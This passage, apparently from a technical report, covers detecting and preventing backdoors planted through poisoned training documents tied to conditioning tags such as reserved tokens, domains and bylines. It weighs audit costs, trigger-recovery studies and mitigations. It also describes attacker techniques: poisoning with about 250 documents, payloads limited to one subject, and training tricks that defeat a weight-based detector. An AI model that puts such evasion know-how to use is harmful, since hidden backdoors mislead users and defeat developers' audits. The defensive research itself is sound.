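An audit compares what the model writes under each tag with what it writes for the same prompt without that tag:

1. List every tag, using the tokenizer's reserved entries and the metadata fields in the training data.
2. Choose prompts on many subjects, including those where bad output would do most harm.
3. Sample several answers to each prompt under each tag, in the format used in training.
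4. Keep the prompt fixed and sample again, first with no tag and then with other tags of the same kind, such as another food writer's byline.
5. Score the answers for harmful or false content, and flag any tag whose scores are much worse than the comparisons.
6. Test the flagged tags on new samples, then read the training documents that carry them.

A test for a malicious tag should replace the tag with another as well as remove it, because removal changes the prompt's format along with its source. A model can do worse without a tag just because it has rarely seen untagged text. Replacing the tag keeps the format the same, and a replacement of the same kind also shows what behavior a user could reasonably expect. If the tag is a reserved token, the replacement should be one the model has seen often, since models behave strangely when given under-trained tokens.

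The number of samples depends on how often the payload appears. If it appears in a fraction p of answers to a prompt, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Thirty samples are enough for a payload that appears in 10% of answers, but one that appears in 1% needs about 300.

Scoring the answers is harder than collecting them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who planted backdoors in a range of open models and then tried to recover the triggers, argue that a defender has to know the payload. A request to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour as reliably as any trigger does, so a search for every large change would mostly find harmless ones. This is a bigger problem in a conditioned model, where every tag is meant to change the output. An audit therefore has to look for particular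 harms, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, and will miss any harm the developer didn't think of.

Hughes and colleagues also ran a test much like this audit. They attached thousands of candidate strings, including 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, to harmful requests and measured how often each string made a model comply, using six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most of the poisoned models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the trigger ranked near the middle. The test could therefore show that something was wrong with a model without identifying the string the attacker had chosen.

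Defenders can also benefit when strings other than the planted trigger activate a payload. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If poisoned tags behave the same way, an auditor could find one by testing a similar tag. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, similar strings soon stopped working during further clean training, so this method may not help with a model poisoned early in pretraining.

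### What an audit costs

The number of tokens an audit generates is

tags × prompts × samples per prompt × tokens per sample

The table assumes 30 samples of 200 tokens for each prompt, and a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second. The comparison samples add little, because many tags can share them. The figure of 5 million domains is for a corpus of 100 million documents. If documents are spread over domains as in Gao and colleagues' corpus, the 100-million-document corpus would have between 1.3 million and 13 million domains.

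| Tags | Prompts per tag | Tokens generated | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reserved tokens | 1,000 | 600 million | 17 hours |
| 5 million domains | 1 | 30 billion | 35 days |
| 5 million domains | 1,000 | 30 trillion | 95 years |

A thorough audit of the domains would generate more tokens than the roughly 17 trillion in the pretraining data of *Step 3.5 Flash*. False alarms also increase with the number of tags. If the scoring wrongly flags 1% of clean tags, a developer would have to investigate one tag after auditing the reserved tokens, but 50,000 after auditing the domains.

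A defender who can guess the wording of the payload has a cheaper test. Instead of waiting for the model to write a harmful passage y in response to prompt x, they can supply the passage and calculate how much tag c raises its probability:

log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

One pass through the model then replaces 30 samples. This would also reveal a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which sampling would usually miss. The test is less useful against bad advice that an attacker could word in many ways.

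### Payloads limited to one subject

Sampling more answers per prompt does not help if none of the prompts is on the attacker's subject. In the earlier example of an author with 10,000 genuine documents, an attacker controlled 93% of the documents under her byline on one subject and none on her other subjects. Suppose an audit uses 1,000 prompts, each on a different subject, and the attacker could have chosen any of 100,000 narrow subjects. The audit would miss the payload 99% of the time.

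A developer who still has the training data can take better prompts from documents that carry the tag. The author's byline appears on 10,250 documents, 250 of them malicious. A random sample of 122 has a 95% chance of including at least one malicious document, and a prompt on that document's subject should bring out the payload. Reading the sampled documents might reveal the attack directly, but a reader could easily overlook a subtle error in medical advice or code.

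An outside auditor usually can't do this. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no training data, because the auditor may work for another organisation or the attacker may have deleted the evidence.

Some backdoors activate only when several conditions are met. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that split the trigger across different parts of the prompt and need every part to be present, as well as attacks triggered by a topic. If a conditioned model accepts two tags together, as CTRL did, a payload could depend on the pair. A set of 100 tags has 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair would take about 50 times as long as testing each tag alone.

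Inferring the trigger from the payload is also difficult when the trigger is a subject or situation rather than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the defender already knew the payload and used the model's internal state to infer the trigger. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Two methods are designed to recover a trigger without a list of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, run the suspect model and look for triggers in its output. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines the weights without running the suspect model.

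| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Khilar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium |
| Backdoors found | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase as the payload, and 5 of 6 with insecure code | 14 of 14 with agreement with a user's wrong answer as the payload |
| False alarms | None in 13 clean models | None in 6 clean models after a correction for training settings |
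| Clean base model needed? | No | Yes, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it |
| How the backdoor got in | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

#### Reconstructing a trigger from the output

Bullwinkel and colleagues first give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings. Their poisoned models often repeated training examples, including poisoned ones that still contained the trigger. The researchers then look for strings that recur in these outputs and treat them as candidate triggers.

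The method then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The output becomes more predictable.
- It differs from what the model would normally write.
- The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in the weights it uses to combine information from different tokens.

Finally, the method tests whether each of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. In the five models with an undetected fixed-phrase backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

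The first step probably won't work on a tag poisoned in pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models until the training stopped improving them, which encourages memorisation. If 250 of 100 million pretraining documents are malicious, an ideal model would reproduce that kind of document about once in 400,000 untagged samples, so a set of 510 samples would have about a 0.13% chance of including one. MeCo adds another obstacle because its loss excludes the tag's tokens. The model never learns to write tags, so even if it repeated a malicious document, it would probably leave out the tag.

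Even a fine-tuned backdoor can be hard to find this way if its trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

A developer who has a list of tags can skip the first two steps and look for the three signs under each tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues used three prompts to rank each candidate trigger for the fixed-phrase backdoor, so testing 5 million domains this way would take about 15 million short runs. But harmless tags would show some of the same signs. For example, a recipe site's tag also makes the output more predictable and different from normal. The signs were weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the output depended on the request as well as the trigger.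 The output of a payload limited to one subject would also depend on the request.

The search for candidates does not require knowing the payload, but the last step used a different test for each payload. For the fixed phrase, the test measured how similar the answers were, and for insecure code, a program checked for security flaws. An auditor of tags would again have to decide which harms to measure.

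Parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time, so an audit might detect a poisoned byline by testing only the author's surname. But results varied widely between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

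Hughes and colleagues had less success recovering the trigger by optimising prompts. A standard gradient-based method found general ways to break the model's refusals but never the planted trigger. They then measured how sharply each token disturbed the model's dependence on the weights responsible for refusal. Combining this with a direct measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, but the defender must know that the payload is a loss of refusals.

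#### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method asks how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's treatment of each token. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect model, then applies the difference ΔW to the representation x(k) of each token k:

score(k) = average size of ΔW · x(k)

The average covers several weight matrices in the same part of a layer, and the method repeats the calculation for different layers. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tuned models:

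z(k) = (score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method returns the token with the highest z in any of the early layers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, it returned one of the trigger's own tokens. Khilar had fixed the scoring rule before creating these triggers.

These conditions were easy compared with pretraining. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, there was only one payload type, and no model had more than about half a billion parameters. Lelle's weight-based detector also worked well on small models but much less well at 7 billion parameters. The method also discards punctuation and very short tokens, so a developer looking for a poisoned reserved token would have to change that rule.

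Khilar found two ways to defeat the method. In the first, the attacker added a penalty to the training loss that kept the trigger's score low. Recovery fell from two out of two to none, while the backdoor still worked every time. In the second, the attacker confined the backdoor to later layers and disguised the earlier ones, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. Both attacks require control of the training process, so someone who only publishes web pages can't carry them out, but a company that downloads a model from a stranger has to consider them.

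#### No clean base after poisoned pretraining

Khilar's method needs a reference model from before the backdoor was introduced. If the malicious documents were in the pretraining data, the base model already contains the backdoor, and so does every model fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights then removes most of the evidence. An earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run is unlikely to help, because developers shuffle their data and malicious documents could appear from the start.

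Training a clean model from scratch for comparison would take as much compute as the original pretraining, and two models trained from different random starting points would differ throughout. Khilar's method also needs several clean models to estimate the normal range.

A developer who adds tags partway through pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did in some of their experiments, is in a better position. A copy of the model saved just before the change would not have been trained on the new reserved tokens. The developer could use it as the reference and continue training it on several sets of documents from trusted sources to get the clean comparisons. This would be expensive, and nobody appears to have tried it. It would also work less well for bylines, because they may have appeared in the ordinary text used for training before the tags were added.

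Bullwinkel and colleagues' method doesn't need a clean base model, but it relies on memorised examples, which pretraining makes much rarer. Auditing the tags directly requires neither a clean base model nor memorised examples, so it is the most practical of the three methods when the list of tags is short.

An auditor who has found a poisoned tag may be able to disable it by changing the model's internal features. *LLM Forensics* studied models with known triggers and identified features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not always control the payload, but removing certain other features suppressed it. Blocking the tag is simpler than removing features if users have no other way to enter it.

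### Keeping malicious documents away from a tag

Developers can prevent some attacks by assigning tags in their own data pipeline instead of relying on the page's content. The address recorded by the crawler is better evidence than one printed on the page, and a list of an author's verified sites is better evidence than a byline. The pipeline should also treat any text that looks like a reserved token as ordinary characters. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes on their own domain or on a large site with user-written pages, because the tag would be accurate. If a byline remains in the text, the model can also learn from it, even if the developer never used it as a tag.

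Checking the corpus for a suspicious name or string is worthwhile, but it can miss triggers. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that models can learn a trigger from documents that never contain it.

#### A minimum number of genuine documents

A developer can limit an attacker's influence by using a tag only if it has a minimum number of genuine documents. A minimum of 1,000, for example, limits 250 malicious documents to a 20% share. But genuine documents are difficult to identify. If the developer counts all documents, the attacker's pages help the tag reach the minimum. Counting only pages that an independent archive recorded years earlier would be safer, though an attacker could buy an old domain. A minimum for the whole tag also doesn't limit the attacker's influence on subjects that the author has rarely covered.

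#### Merging rare domains

Replacing rare domains with "unknown" is easier, because it only requires counting how often each domain appears. Gao and colleagues tried two cutoffs for rarity in models with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Domains that kept their own tag | Share of documents tagged "unknown" | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 56.7 |
| Largest 2% | 34.9% | 56.3 |
| Largest 0.2% | 58.4% | 56.4 |
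| None (standard training) | – | 55.7 |

Merging reduced the 1-point gain from tags by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference between the two cutoffs could be noise. Only the stricter cutoff would remove the tag of a domain with 250 malicious documents.

Merging dilutes the malicious documents with text from every other small domain. If 58.4% of the 50,000 genuine documents on the earlier subject are tagged "unknown", 250 malicious documents make up 0.8% of the "unknown" documents on that subject, compared with 100% of the documents tagged with the attacker's own domain. But on a subject with only 500 genuine documents, the share would still be 46%.

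Limiting tags to the largest domains also makes an audit much faster. Keeping the largest 0.2% of 5 million domains leaves 10,000 tags to test, which would take the server in the earlier example about 70 days instead of 95 years.

Small, trustworthy sites would lose their tags along with the attacker's. A patient could no longer request text in the style of a rare-disease charity by entering its address. If a user typed an address that wasn't on the list, the product would also have to replace it with "unknown". Otherwise the model would interpret the unfamiliar address from its individual words, as it does with invented addresses.

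#### Dropping tags at random

Developers can also leave the tag off a random fraction d of documents. This reduces the number of malicious documents with the tag from m to m(1 − d), but the malicious share of tagged documents stays the same because genuine documents lose their tags at the same rate. If d is 50%, about 125 of 250 malicious documents keep the tag. That might be too few for a simple backdoor, since 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. An attacker could compensate by publishing twice as many documents.

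The other 125 malicious documents would have no tag, so they could expose the attack on a rare subject, as could those that land in a cooldown. The closest published test is the MeCo variant with 10% untagged text throughout training, which did almost as well on benchmarks as the usual cooldown. It included no poisoned documents, so it shows only that dropping a few tags has little effect on benchmark performance.

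### Limiting the tags that users can enter

A product can accept only tags that have passed an audit. This works well for reserved tokens and for a separate URL field, where software can check the input against a list before the model receives it. This restriction would also block the invented addresses that slightly improved MeCo's benchmark scores, but that is a small loss.

The list offers less protection when a tag is ordinary text, such as a byline, because blocking people's names would break many ordinary requests. The restriction also stops working when the developer releases the weights, because anyone who runs the model can enter any tag. And a tag that passed the audit may still trigger a payload on a subject that the audit didn't cover.

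### Carrying the source in a separate embedding

Another approach is to keep information about the source out of the text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give every token a second label that records where it came from. The four possible sources are the product's operator, the model itself, the user or other trusted content, and untrusted outside content. The model's input for token t from source r becomes

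E_token(t) + α · E_source(r)

where each E is a table of learned embeddings and α sets the strength of the source signal. A second set of learned numbers changes how much tokens from one source can draw on tokens from another. It starts with values that strongly discourage the user's and the model's own tokens from drawing on untrusted content.

Zhang, Huang and Gu added these parts to existing models and fine-tuned them, first on general tasks and then on examples with instructions hidden in untrusted text. They report that attackers' instructions almost never succeeded on four test sets, but succeeded 17% to 33% of the time against an unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The modified model's answers to ordinary requests were about as good as the original's.

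The same design could carry conditioning tags. Nothing a user types or an attacker publishes could produce a source label, so ordinary text could not accidentally be converted into reserved tokens. A web page could still contain a byline, but the model would have a separate signal showing that the page came from an untrusted source.

However, Zhang, Huang and Gu assume that the application assigns every label correctly and that the attacker can't influence the labeling. They designed the system to stop malicious instructions in a finished model's input, and did not test it against poisoned training data. If the pipeline gives an attacker's pages a trusted label during pretraining, the model will learn to associate that label with their content. A label for a single small domain would be especially vulnerable, like a rare reserved token.
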